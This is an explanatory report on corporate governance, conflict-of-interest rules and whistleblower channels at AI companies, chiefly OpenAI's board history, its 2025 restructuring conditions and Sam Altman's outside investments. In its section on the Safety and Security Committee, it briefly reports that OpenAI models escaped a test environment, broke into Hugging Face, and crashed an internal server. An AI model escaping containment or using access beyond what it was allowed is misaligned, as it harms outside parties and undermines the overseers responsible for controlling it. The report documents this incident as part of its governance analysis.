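# Governance guidelines, conflict-of-interest policies and whistleblower channels at AI companies

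## What the three kinds of rules are and what they are meant to do

Corporate governance guidelines, conflict-of-interest policies and internal reporting channels are rules that a company writes for the people who run it and work in it. Governance guidelines are a board's written statement of how it works, including who may be a director, what committees exist, and how the board evaluates and replaces the chief executive. A conflict of interest arises when a person deciding for the company has a private interest that could sway the decision. A conflict-of-interest policy sets out which private interests people must disclose and who decides whether a conflict exists. An internal reporting channel is a hotline, form or named official through which staff can report wrongdoing or danger inside the company, sometimes anonymously.

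Many American listed companies have had all three kinds of rules since the early 2000s, when Congress and the stock exchanges tightened their requirements after a run of accounting scandals. AI companies now also use them to help support their promises about safety. OpenAI and Anthropic build systems they describe as potentially dangerous, with money from investors who expect a return, and promise to put safety ahead of revenue when the two conflict. In March 2024, OpenAI announced new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous hotline together.

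### One release decision

Suppose an AI company has finished a new model, and a rival will release a comparable one in about ten days. The safety staff want another month to rerun one test for dangerous capabilities with better tools, because the first result was unclear. The chief executive wants to launch next week. One of the seven directors also owns a large stake in a start-up that will sell a product built on the model.

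Guidelines affect who makes this decision and what they know when they make it. Without guidelines, the chief executive would probably decide alone, and the directors might hear about the launch afterwards. Guidelines can require the board or one of its committees to decide on any release above a certain level of risk. They can require that directors receive test results several days before the meeting and that the head of safety present them in person. They can let directors question staff and hire outside experts without asking the chief executive, and set aside part of each meeting for directors to talk without executives present. They also state how the board reviews and replaces the chief executive, which matters because a board that could not realistically dismiss its chief executive will find it hard to refuse that person's requests. Guidelines don't settle whether the month is worth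 taking, and a well-informed board that follows every procedure can still vote to launch.

The conflict policy covers the director who owns part of the start-up. She discloses the stake in the directors' annual questionnaire or when the launch reaches the agenda. The general counsel or a board committee reviews it and decides whether it is large enough to matter. If it is, she recuses herself, which means she leaves the room, does not vote and, under a strict policy, does not lobby her colleagues beforehand. The directors without such a stake then decide, and the minutes record that they knew about hers.

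A conflict-of-interest policy can fail at disclosure, review or recusal. Disclosure depends on the honesty and memory of the person with the interest. A general counsel who reports to the chief executive is badly placed to review the chief executive's own holdings. Recusal at the vote comes too late if the director spent the previous month shaping the proposal. Even when all three steps work, recusing one of seven directors leaves the decision to the other six, who may all have a financial interest in it because they own shares in the company.

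A reporting channel matters most when the information reaching the board is wrong. Suppose a test engineer learns that the directors' summary lists an unclear result as a pass, and her manager, under pressure to ship, will not correct it. She files a report with someone outside her line of management, who judges how urgent it is, checks the facts and takes it to a director who can act on it. Meanwhile, the company has to make sure nobody retaliates against her with dismissal, demotion or loss of pay.

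Speed matters a great deal here, because an investigation that takes six weeks ends long after the launch. The channel's scope matters too. If it accepts only reports of illegal conduct or breaches of company rules, the false summary probably qualifies, but the underlying disagreement about the month does not, because launching early is a judgement that breaks no rule. Using the channel also doesn't give the engineer a vote, so a director can believe her report and launch anyway.

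### Personal conflicts and the conflict between safety and revenue

An ordinary conflict policy protects the company from a person's outside interests. It works only when the private interest conflicts with the company's and people without that private interest can take over the decision. The start-up stake meets both conditions. The tension between safety and revenue meets neither, because revenue is the company's own interest and is shared by everyone who holds its equity, including the founders, the investors, most of the directors, and very likely the safety staff who are asking for the month. If owning shares were a ground for recusal, almost nobody would be left to vote.

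American law puts the boundary in the same place. Since 2025, Section 144 of Delaware's corporation law, which covers transactions in which directors have an interest, has excluded from its definition of "material interest" any benefit that goes to the corporation or its stockholders generally. The stock exchanges reason similarly about independent directors, who have no job at the company and no tie to it that would impair their judgement. According to Weil's *Requirements for Public Company Boards* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the rules, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) does not regard even a large shareholding as a bar to independence, because its concern is independence from management. Nasdaq takes much the same view. This makes sense if the worry is executives enriching themselves at shareholders' expense, because a director with shares has a reason to stop them. But a director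 whose fortune depends on an early launch can also count as independent when voting on it.

This can go badly even if nobody is corrupt, as an invented example shows. Suppose a month's delay for extra testing costs the company $500 million and lowers the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. Such an accident would cost the company $20 billion and people outside it $100 billion. The company's expected saving from the testing is 1 per cent of $20 billion, or $200 million, which is less than the delay costs. Counting everyone, the expected saving is $1.2 billion, so the delay is clearly worth it. Directors who have no outside interests but think only of the company's financial interest would still launch next week.

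Shareholders have good reason to care about safety, up to a point. If the testing lowered the risk by three points, the company's own expected saving would be $600 million, and it would wait out of self-interest. Shareholders have less reason to care when the losses fall on outsiders, and limited liability weakens that reason further, since they can lose no more than their shares are worth, however large the harm.

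The public benefit corporation partly closes this gap. It is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. Anthropic has this form, and OpenAI's business has had it since October 2025. Its directors may openly take the $100 billion into account, though directors of an ordinary corporation could usually justify the month too, by pointing to long-term value. But the form does more to permit the extra testing than to require it. Under the Delaware statute, a balancing decision stands if the directors were informed and disinterested and if some person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve it. A decision to launch would easily meet that test. Under the same statute, owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in this balancing, unless it would in an ordinary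 corporation.

A rule aimed at the tension itself could not depend on people declaring an interest, since everyone has the same one. It would need a trigger fixed in advance, such as a test result above which a release requires a separate decision. The people making that decision should gain nothing from the launch, so they should probably receive a flat fee, hold no shares and serve a term that investors cannot cut short. They would also need direct access to the safety staff, so that they did not have to rely on management's summary. The default matters too, because if the launch proceeds unless they object, time pressure favours the launch.

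The rule also has to be somewhere the board cannot amend it just before it would apply. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* allows this. Under that law, the board manages the company except where the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise, and the certificate can assign the board's powers to other people.

Such a rule has drawbacks. People who gain nothing from a launch also lose little by delaying one, so they may be too cautious, and a company that waits alone may lose the market to a less careful rival. A law binding every developer would ease the second problem. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) proposes one, an amendment to corporate law that would require AI start-ups to have a board-level AI safety committee. But the paper also notes that venture capital investors usually take board seats as a condition of investing,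 and that the board answers to stockholders, among whom those investors often hold most of the votes. A committee drawn from such a board would listen to the safety staff but still share the investors' interest in launching.

### What American rules already require

The most detailed requirements come from the stock exchanges. Rule 303A.09, in NYSE's *303A.00 Corporate Governance Standards* (2016), obliges listed companies to adopt governance guidelines and post them online. The guidelines must cover seven subjects:

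- director qualification standards, including independence;
- director responsibilities, such as attendance and reading papers in advance;
- directors' access to management and to independent advisers;
- director pay;
- orientation and continuing education;
- management succession, including how the board selects and reviews the chief executive and what happens in an emergency;
- a yearly self-evaluation by the board.

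The topics that the New York Stock Exchange requires guidelines to cover do not include products, risk or safety, so a company can comply fully even if its guidelines never mention its products. Nasdaq has no equivalent requirement. Weil's comparison has "Not addressed" in the Nasdaq column, and NACD (2019), the American association of corporate directors, describes guidelines as voluntary for Nasdaq-listed companies.

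NYSE and Nasdaq both require a code of conduct covering directors, officers and employees. NYSE's rule 303A.10 defines a conflict of interest broadly, as any case where a private interest "interferes in any way - or even appears to interfere" with the company's interests. The code should prohibit such conflicts and give people a way to disclose potential ones. Only the board or a board committee may grant an executive officer or director a waiver, meaning formal permission to do what the code forbids, and the company must disclose the waiver within four business days. The company must also make sure employees know that it will not allow retaliation for good-faith reports. Nasdaq's rule covers fewer topics but is firmer about procedure. The code must provide for prompt and consistent enforcement, protection for people who report questionable behaviour, and a fair process for deciding whether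 someone broke it. Nasdaq also requires companies to disclose the reasons for a waiver.

Separate rules cover related-person transactions, which are deals between a company and one of its directors, executives, large shareholders or their families, or a firm in which any of these people has a material interest. Item 404 of Regulation S-K, a disclosure rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), requires companies to report such deals above $120,000 and describe how they review them, but it doesn't forbid them. According to Weil, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) requires the audit committee or another independent body of the board to review each deal beforehand and prohibit any that is inconsistent with the interests of the company and its shareholders. Nasdaq asks for appropriate review on an ongoing basis.

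The independence tests allow large payments to big suppliers. A director who currently works for a supplier fails NYSE's fixed test only if the listed company paid that supplier more than $1 million or 2 per cent of the supplier's revenue, whichever is greater, in any of the last three years. A chip or cloud company with revenue of $100 billion could therefore receive $2 billion a year without its employee failing the test. The board must still judge whether the relationship is material.

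The rest of the baseline for listed companies comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 301 requires audit committees to set up procedures for complaints, including confidential and anonymous ones from employees, but only for complaints about accounting and auditing. Section 406 requires a company to disclose whether it has a code of ethics for its chief executive and senior financial officers and, if not, why. As Securities Law Blog's *NASDAQ Amends Rules For Waivers To Code Of Conduct* (2023) notes, this requirement applies to every company that reports under the Securities Exchange Act, which can include unlisted companies.

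Section 806 protects employees of such companies from retaliation and lets them take a complaint to the Labor Department and then to court. It covers reports of what the employee reasonably believes to be mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of SEC rules, or a breach of federal law on shareholder fraud. The engineer with the false test summary would have a claim under it only if she could connect the summary to such a deception, most plausibly of investors. AI-specific statutes such as California's SB 53 of 2025 fill part of this gap.

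Delaware law works differently because it applies to companies incorporated there, whether or not they have listed shares. It starts from the duty of loyalty, which requires directors and officers to act for the company and not for themselves. Section 144 tells them how to handle a transaction that puts that duty in question, though it used to do rather little. Rohrbacher, Zeberkiewicz and Uebler (2020), in *Finding Safe Harbor*, argued that the legislature had adopted it only to keep such transactions from being automatically voidable, and that courts and lawyers had read too much into it.

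The 2025 rewrite made it much stronger. A transaction in which a director or officer has an interest is now safe if any one of the following holds:

- a majority of the disinterested directors, knowing the material facts, approve it in good faith and without gross negligence;
- disinterested stockholders approve it in an informed and uncoerced vote;
- it is fair to the corporation and its stockholders.

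If most of the board has an interest, the first route requires a committee of at least two disinterested directors. Deals with a controlling stockholder must meet separate and sometimes stricter conditions. According to a casebook on H2O, an open platform for law teaching, meeting the conditions now also bars damages and court orders over the conflict, as well as protecting the deal from being undone. The protection covers some transactions from before the change, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) points out. Until the courts rule on the question, a teaching note, H2O's *DGCL § 144* (2026), reads the section as a safe harbour rather than the only permissible route. Directors therefore have a strong legal reason to follow the disclosure and approval steps of a conflict policy.

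The oversight duty bears more directly on the release decision. It is the part of the duty of loyalty that requires directors to try in good faith to monitor the company's central risks, and it is usually called the *Caremark* duty, after a 1996 case. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court said directors can breach it by failing altogether to set up a system of reporting and controls, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring it. A plaintiff has to show bad faith, not just poor monitoring.

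For a long time, claims that directors had failed in their duty of oversight almost never survived. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which followed a deadly listeria outbreak traced to the privately held ice cream maker Blue Bell, the Delaware Supreme Court let a claim proceed because the complaint supported an inference that the company had no board-level system for monitoring food safety. A claim against Boeing's directors survived on similar grounds in 2021. On this reasoning, an AI company's board runs a real legal risk if it never asks about model safety. The risk is much smaller if the board hears the test results and launches the model anyway, especially where no law forbids the launch, because Delaware courts have been reluctant to treat a bad business risk as a failure of oversight.

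| Rule | Companies it binds | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| NYSE guidelines and code | NYSE-listed companies; foreign issuers may follow home-country practice | NYSE |
| Nasdaq code and related-party review | Nasdaq-listed companies, with exceptions for foreign issuers | Nasdaq |
| Sarbanes-Oxley 301 | Listed companies | The exchanges and the SEC |
| Sarbanes-Oxley 406 and Item 404 | Companies that report to the SEC, listed or not | The SEC |
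| Sarbanes-Oxley 806 | Companies that report to the SEC, and their contractors in some cases | The employee, through the Labor Department and the courts |
| Delaware section 144 and the oversight duty | All Delaware corporations, private or listed | Stockholders, usually suing on the company's behalf |
| Public benefit balancing duty | Delaware public benefit corporations, private or listed | Stockholders with a large enough holding |

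A company that goes public on the NYSE must post its governance guidelines and code by the day its share offering closes or within five business days of listing, whichever comes first, but it has a year to reach a majority of independent directors. A controlled company, where a single holder or group has more than half the votes for directors, doesn't need that majority but must still have the guidelines and the code.

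### Who can enforce an internal policy

If the director with the start-up stake ignores the policy, stays in the room and votes, her fellow directors can censure her or ask her to resign, and shareholders can vote her out. They have few other options.

An exchange can enforce its standards against a company because, as Perkins Coie's *Public Company Handbook* explains, the company agrees to them when it lists. According to Weil, the sanctions are a public reprimand letter, suspension or delisting. The exchange checks that a suitable code exists and that the company discloses waivers, but it does not review whether a director should have left a particular meeting. Delisting would also mostly hurt the shareholders.

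Employees are in a weak position too. The NYSE lets companies write their codes so that they preserve at-will employment, which in most American states means an employer can dismiss someone for any reason the law does not forbid. Some state courts have treated promises in staff handbooks as binding, and employers respond by adding disclaimers. An employee who loses her job after using the hotline will usually need a statute to sue under, because the policy alone may not give her a legal claim. Investors who relied on a code have also had difficulty suing. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a securities fraud claim against Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had broken its ethics code, because the court considered such codes inherently aspirational.

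Stockholders can sue over the underlying Delaware duties, but the internal policy is then only evidence. To enforce a public benefit corporation's balancing duty, they must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares, or about $10 billion of stock in a private company worth $500 billion. Once the company lists its shares, $2 million worth is enough. People outside the company, who would bear most of the harm in the example above, cannot sue under the public benefit corporation statute.

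A company can change its own rules or waive them. Hilton Grand Vacations' *Corporate Governance Guidelines* (2025) are typical of an NYSE-listed firm in that the board adopts them and a board committee reviews them "from time to time". *Transparency & Authenticity*, the code of the insurance group Ryan Specialty, lets the board or its audit committee waive any violation by a director or executive officer at its discretion, subject to the disclosure that the SEC and NYSE require. A private company's board can grant the same waiver without disclosing it, unless it has promised otherwise.

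## OpenAI's board rules after the dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI once announced a voting rule for conflicts between investors' returns and the company's mission, which ordinary conflict-of-interest policies don't cover. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across all subjects, benefits all of humanity. In March 2019 it set up a for-profit partnership to raise billions of dollars for computing power. The nonprofit's board stayed in control, and the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in.

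### The 2019 voting rule

When OpenAI (2019) announced the partnership, it set two limits on the nonprofit's directors. Directors who had a financial stake in the partnership always had to be a minority of the board. Directors with stakes also could not vote on matters "where the interests of limited partners and OpenAI Nonprofit's mission may conflict", such as payouts to the limited partners, who were the investors and employees.

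The cap on stakes guaranteed that a majority of directors would remain to decide when those with stakes were excluded. The board had eight members in March 2019, so at most three could hold a stake. OpenAI did not explain in the announcement who decided whether a matter, such as a model launch, fell under the rule. It also did not address indirect interests, although director Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation was an investor.

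OpenAI added that it "may update our implementation as the world changes". In October 2025 it replaced the partnership with a public benefit corporation. Neither limit appears in its agreement with California about that change or in its own description of the new structure. The agreement requires a majority of independent directors and lets the company's board decide who is independent. A version of the voting rule may survive in an internal policy, but neither document mentions one.

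### The dismissal of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors explained little more at the time, and more of their account has emerged gradually since.

According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that the committee had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the board that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. Directors were surprised to learn that he personally owned OpenAI's start-up fund.

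Sworn testimony revealed more in 2026, when Elon Musk, an OpenAI cofounder, took the company to trial. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the directors who dismissed Altman, testified that he had spent months gathering evidence (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). Other directors and executives described Altman's resistance to the board's oversight. In recorded testimony, another former director used the phrase "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*). Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, said that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

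Altman mostly answered such accusations by asking to see the specific testimony or saying he was unaware of them. The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). But Musk had claimed that OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled his board.

The directors had enough votes to dismiss Altman but very little other support. Greg Brockman, the president, quit the same day. Fan and Nguyen cite his account that only one member of the management team had known about the dismissal in advance. Two days later Murati, whom the board had just made interim chief executive, was pressing the directors to resign and bring Altman back. Fortune (2023) reported that the chief strategy officer and chief operating officer were doing the same.

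Microsoft, the main investor, offered to hire Altman and all of OpenAI's staff. The vast majority of the 770 employees then signed a letter suggesting they would follow him unless the board resigned, according to TRT World's *Sam Altman to return as OpenAI CEO*. Sutskever also signed it. In text messages reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Directionally very bad*, Altman suggested to Murati late on 19 November that staff sign a petition saying they would quit. Employees also had money at stake because the dismissal endangered a planned sale of their shares, as the advocacy group Public Citizen pointed out to California's attorney general.

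Altman returned within five days, under a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo. Only D'Angelo had served on the previous board.

The 2019 rule could not counter this pressure. It kept people with a stake from voting when investors' interests and the mission conflicted, but the pressure came from people with a stake who had no vote. They could leave, and most of what made OpenAI valuable would have gone with them. Verfassungsblog (2026), an academic blog on constitutional law, treats the episode as evidence that governance mechanisms have limited power against profit motives. That is probably right, though it may understate how badly the directors prepared. A board that had secured its senior managers' support beforehand and given its reasons might have kept enough staff to survive.

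### The WilmerHale review

The new board's account is based on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which a special committee of directors hired in December 2023. According to the summary that OpenAI released in March 2024, the firm held dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It blamed the dismissal on a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board. It found that worries about the safety or security of OpenAI's products had not prompted the decision, and neither had the company's finances or the speed at which it was developing AI.

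The review criticised the directors for acting quickly, without giving key stakeholders notice, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. But it found that their public statement had accurately given their reasons, and that they had acted within their broad discretion. It concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". After hearing the findings, the new board expressed full confidence in him and returned him to the board.

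The statement about product safety seems to conflict with the complaints about GPT-4, but both can be true if the old directors were worried about being misinformed and did not think GPT-4 itself was dangerous. That distinction matters little for a board's ability to supervise safety, because directors who cannot trust what the chief executive tells them about safety approvals will struggle to judge whether a product is safe.

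The review's summary did not explain what caused the loss of trust, as Fortune (2024) noted. OpenAI never released a full report, so the public has the review's conclusions but almost none of the evidence behind them. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes a New Yorker investigation in which Altman said he believed that every director who joined after his return had been briefed orally on the review. An unnamed source told the magazine that this was "an absolute, outright lie".

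### The measures of March 2024

OpenAI announced its governance reforms together with the summary. It also added three directors with experience of running or overseeing large organisations: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo. The announcement gave very uneven detail about the four reforms:

- **New corporate governance guidelines.** OpenAI gave neither their text nor a description of what they cover.
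- **A stronger conflict-of-interest policy.** OpenAI did not say what the old policy had required or what had changed.
- **An anonymous whistleblower hotline.** It is open to all employees and contractors, and OpenAI later published a policy on raising concerns.
- **New board committees.** OpenAI named one, a Mission & Strategy committee that would focus on carrying out the core mission, but gave no members or powers.

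OpenAI had no duty to publish more, because it was private and therefore not subject to stock exchange rules. Its 2025 agreement with California refers to a document called "Corporate Governance Guidelines" but does not reproduce the text.

Without the text of the board's guidelines, outsiders can still see who sits on the board and that Altman kept his job. But they cannot tell whether the board broke its guidelines over a particular model launch, because OpenAI has published neither what the guidelines required nor what the board did. Even if there is no apparent violation, they cannot tell whether the board followed rules that constrained it or the rules were too loose to break.

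Directors can still hold one another to unpublished guidelines, and a regulator or court can demand to see them. But unpublished guidelines are much weaker support for a promise to the public, because the public has to trust the board about both what the rules are and whether it follows them.

### The conditions set by California and Delaware

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring under which the nonprofit would have given up control of the business. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, it decided to keep the nonprofit in control (Fortune, 2025). Both officials had power over the plan because Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, in this case all of humanity, and California's supervises charitable assets held in the state.

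The restructuring went ahead in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. Both states attached conditions, set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and summarised in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Several bear directly on the board:

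- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to reduce risk, and can halt a release even when the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company but can attend its board meetings and receives its board papers.
- The company must have "robust" governance guidelines and conflict policies, and needs the foundation's written approval to amend the guidelines.
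- The company must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

The most important condition is that, on safety and security issues, the company's board must decide by the mission alone and disregard everything else, including what stockholders stand to gain or lose. This is stricter than a public benefit corporation's usual duty to balance competing interests. In the hypothetical case of the extra month of testing, OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the $500 million the delay would cost the company.

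The clause is in the company's certificate of incorporation, in an article that the company cannot amend without the foundation's written approval, so it is much harder to change than a board policy. It is also harder to police than the 2019 rule. An auditor could use a list of directors' stakes and a record of votes to tell whether someone with a stake had voted, but nobody can inspect a director's reasons. A director could also argue sincerely that an early launch serves the mission, because revenue pays for safety research or keeps OpenAI ahead of a less careful rival.

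Not For Private Gain, a coalition of former OpenAI employees and legal advocates, asked the attorneys general in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) to require the committee to record its reasoning in writing when it makes each important decision. Such records would make it riskier for directors to act on a commercial motive, though they would not prove what the directors really thought. The coalition also regretted that the clause leaves out lobbying and other decisions where profit and mission can conflict. OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security".

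The foundation has its own financial interest in growth. At the restructuring it held 26 per cent of the company, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant that gives it more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that the old caps on returns are gone. OpenAI argues that the stake links the foundation's resources to the company's success. Not For Private Gain worries that the warrant rewards speed when caution might be better for the public. Even a foundation director who owns no shares must therefore decide on delays that could cost the foundation money.

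### How the Safety and Security Committee has used its powers

The board created the committee in May 2024, before these conditions existed. Its members were then Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman, so the chief executive helped to oversee his own company's safety decisions. Altman left the committee that September. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, became chair, with D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general, as members. A board resolution that month set out the committee's authority. California's memorandum quotes a line of the resolution, but OpenAI has not published the full text.

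The best evidence that the committee uses its powers comes from the Musk trial. Kolter testified that it had formally asked for a model's delay twice, and that its requests for more information had held up other models many times. He said he had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026) called this encouraging, but noted that nobody outside OpenAI knows when or why the committee stepped in. The two formal requests suggest that the committee has some real influence, but they don't show whether it would hold back a model that OpenAI badly wanted to release, or whether the company would accept that decision without objecting.

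In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". AI agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched it and resumed its cyber tests three days later.

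These were safety decisions about internal testing, made well before any release. They appear to fall within the committee's authority, which extends to model development, but OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee about them. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the company's investigation of the incident.

The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the foundation employs anyone to help them supervise the company. California's memorandum requires the company to supply staff and resources that the foundation reasonably requests, free of charge. If the two disagree, the foundation's board decides. The foundation's directors can therefore use this contractual right if the committee is short of staff.

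### Two boards with mostly the same members

Nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI and joined the foundation's board on 9 September 2026. OpenAI's *Our structure* says the overlap exists "to avoid fragmented governance" and to ensure that the mission and commercial success advance together.

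This argument has some merit, because directors who attend the company's meetings know far more about it than a separate charity board would, and the old board had complained that it was not kept informed. But the overlap weakens every condition that relies on the foundation to check the company. For example, the company needs the foundation's approval to amend its governance guidelines, and the nine shared directors can give that approval by themselves if a majority vote is enough. A director who voted for the change at the company would then be approving her own decision at the foundation.

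Delaware and California both required a second foundation-only director within a year, but they worded the requirement differently. Delaware asked for at least two foundation directors, including the committee's chair, who do not serve on the company's board. California asked that, in addition to the chair, "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means someone already on the board in October 2025, Christiano's appointment satisfies Delaware's wording but perhaps not California's. Even OpenAI's critics count the requirement as met. In early November 2026, OpenAI's page listed Christiano as a director but still described the second foundation-only seat as a future change.

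The conditions also require yearly training for directors who serve on both boards, so that they understand their duty to the mission. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training. At the time of the restructuring, CalMatters (2025) asked OpenAI how it would preserve the foundation's independence and got no reply.

In July 2026 the boards gained two more shared directors, the finance executives David Vélez and Robin Vince. Not For Private Gain noted that both run companies that are large enough OpenAI customers to be featured on OpenAI's website, which may create conflicts of interest. OpenAI lists both directors as independent, but outsiders cannot tell whether that judgement was lenient without knowing the standard the board applied.

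OpenAI Report Card, published by campaigners in October 2026, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. It describes a board with nine shared members out of eleven as overwhelmingly conflicted and interprets the timing of Christiano's appointment, soon after the Hugging Face incident, as public relations. OpenAI says it has "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today" and points out that the foundation can replace the company's directors at any time.

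The report card is an advocacy document, and some of its claims need to be read carefully. It says the memorandum requires the foundation to staff the safety committee properly, but the memorandum requires the company to meet the foundation's reasonable requests. It also says OpenAI removed safety from its mission. The memorandum leaves the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation unchanged, so this claim seems to be about how OpenAI words its mission elsewhere. The report card's facts about the overlap match OpenAI's, and the disagreement is over whether people can serve both bodies faithfully.

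### Removing the chief executive

Since October 2025, dismissing OpenAI's chief executive has required the votes of two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors, according to *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026) in the trade newsletter Shopifreaks. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. The newsletter took this from court documents containing an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor. Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyers had hired Schizer as an expert witness, so the claim deserves some caution until the bylaws themselves are available.

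Eight of the nine current shared directors are not employees. If the report is accurate and nobody else sits on the company's board, dismissal takes six of those eight votes, only one more than a simple majority, and any three of the eight can block it.

A majority of the foundation's directors might also get around the threshold by replacing the company's directors with people who would dismiss the chief executive. Kolter and Christiano could vote on that replacement, so if a simple majority suffices, they would need only four of the foundation's other nine directors. But replacing a whole board to dismiss one person would be slow and very public, and staff and investors could resist much as they did in 2023.

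WilmerHale criticised the lack of notice, inquiry and a chance to respond. A higher threshold might make a hasty dismissal less likely, but six directors can skip those steps as easily as five. A required notice period or hearing would address the problem more directly, without making it harder to remove someone after a proper inquiry.

The threshold also shows how much publication matters. When a controversy over Nvidia's chief executive arose in November 2026, Mint's *Do Nvidia bylaws allow its board to remove Jensen Huang* could answer the question from bylaws filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission. A majority of the directors in office, six on a board of eleven, can remove him with or without cause. OpenAI's equivalent rule came to public attention about seven months after its adoption, and only because someone had sued.

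### Conditions a state can enforce and guidelines a board can rewrite

In early 2025, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit could probably have voted, without telling anyone, to end the safety committee's power to stop a release. Under a memorandum with California, the foundation must now give the state advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. It has also agreed that the committee "will continue to have" the power to halt releases. California could take a breach to the Superior Court in San Francisco, whose jurisdiction OpenAI has accepted. The memorandum ends only if both sides consent in writing.

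The company's governance guidelines would be easier to change. The foundation would have to approve a change, but the memorandum does not list the guidelines among the changes that require 21 days' notice to California. OpenAI must give Delaware advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might cover a major revision. Neither notice provision gives the state an express veto or requires OpenAI to tell the public.

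State enforcement has weak points too. It depends on two elected officials with limited staff and many other duties, though California can hire experts on some major transactions at the foundation's expense. People who might suffer from an unsafe release are not parties to the memorandum. Some of its terms would also be hard to enforce in court. A judge could easily determine whether the second foundation-only director was in place by the deadline, but would find it much harder to decide whether guidelines are "robust" or whether a director who approved a launch had thought only of the mission.

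## Sam Altman's outside investments and OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policy

Sam Altman owns no shares in OpenAI directly, but he has large stakes in companies that do business with it. He acquired holdings in hundreds of start-ups while running the start-up investor Y Combinator, and he kept investing after he became OpenAI's chief executive. These stakes are private interests of the kind that ordinary conflict-of-interest policies address, unlike the interest in OpenAI's revenue that almost everyone at the company shares. They are the best available test of the conflict-of-interest policy that OpenAI strengthened in March 2024.

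### What Altman and Brockman own

On 12 May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The values below come from The Indian Express' *Sam Altman held over $2 billion in stakes in OpenAI partner firms* and are for 31 December 2025, except Reddit's, which is for 2024.

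| Company | Business | Value of Altman's stake |
|---|---|---|
| Helion Energy | Nuclear fusion power | $1.7 billion |
| Stripe | Financial software | $633 million |
| Retro Biosciences | Anti-ageing drugs | $258 million |
| Cerebras | Computer chips | $3.2 million |
| Reddit | Online forums | Sold by the end of 2025; over $600 million on the day it listed in 2024 |
| Lattice | Staff-management software | Not reported |
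| Humane | AI devices | Not reported |
| Software Applications | AI software | Not reported |
| Formation Bio | Drug development | Not reported |

The three largest stakes total about $2.6 billion, roughly two-thirds of it in Helion. Altman has also pledged start-up shares as collateral for a JPMorgan credit line that he uses to invest in more companies, according to an April 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Mint. If the shares lost much of their value, the bank could presumably ask for more collateral, so their valuations may matter to him even if he doesn't plan to sell.

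The list leaves out some ties. Altman co-founded Merge Labs, which works on connecting brains to computers, and OpenAI said in January 2026 that it was investing in the company. He sits on Merge's board but owns no equity, according to his spokesperson. His family office, Hydrazine, owns shares in the rocket maker Stoke Space. OpenAI has only held talks with Stoke.

Altman also used to own the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. *Sam Altman's reputation gets dragged further into the mud* (Meyer, 2024) reports that former director Helen Toner said Altman had not told the board he owned the fund, while claiming to have no financial interest in OpenAI. Altman gave up control of the fund in April 2024. Owning a fund does not necessarily entitle the owner to its profits, but a board needs to know about the ownership before it can find out whether it does.

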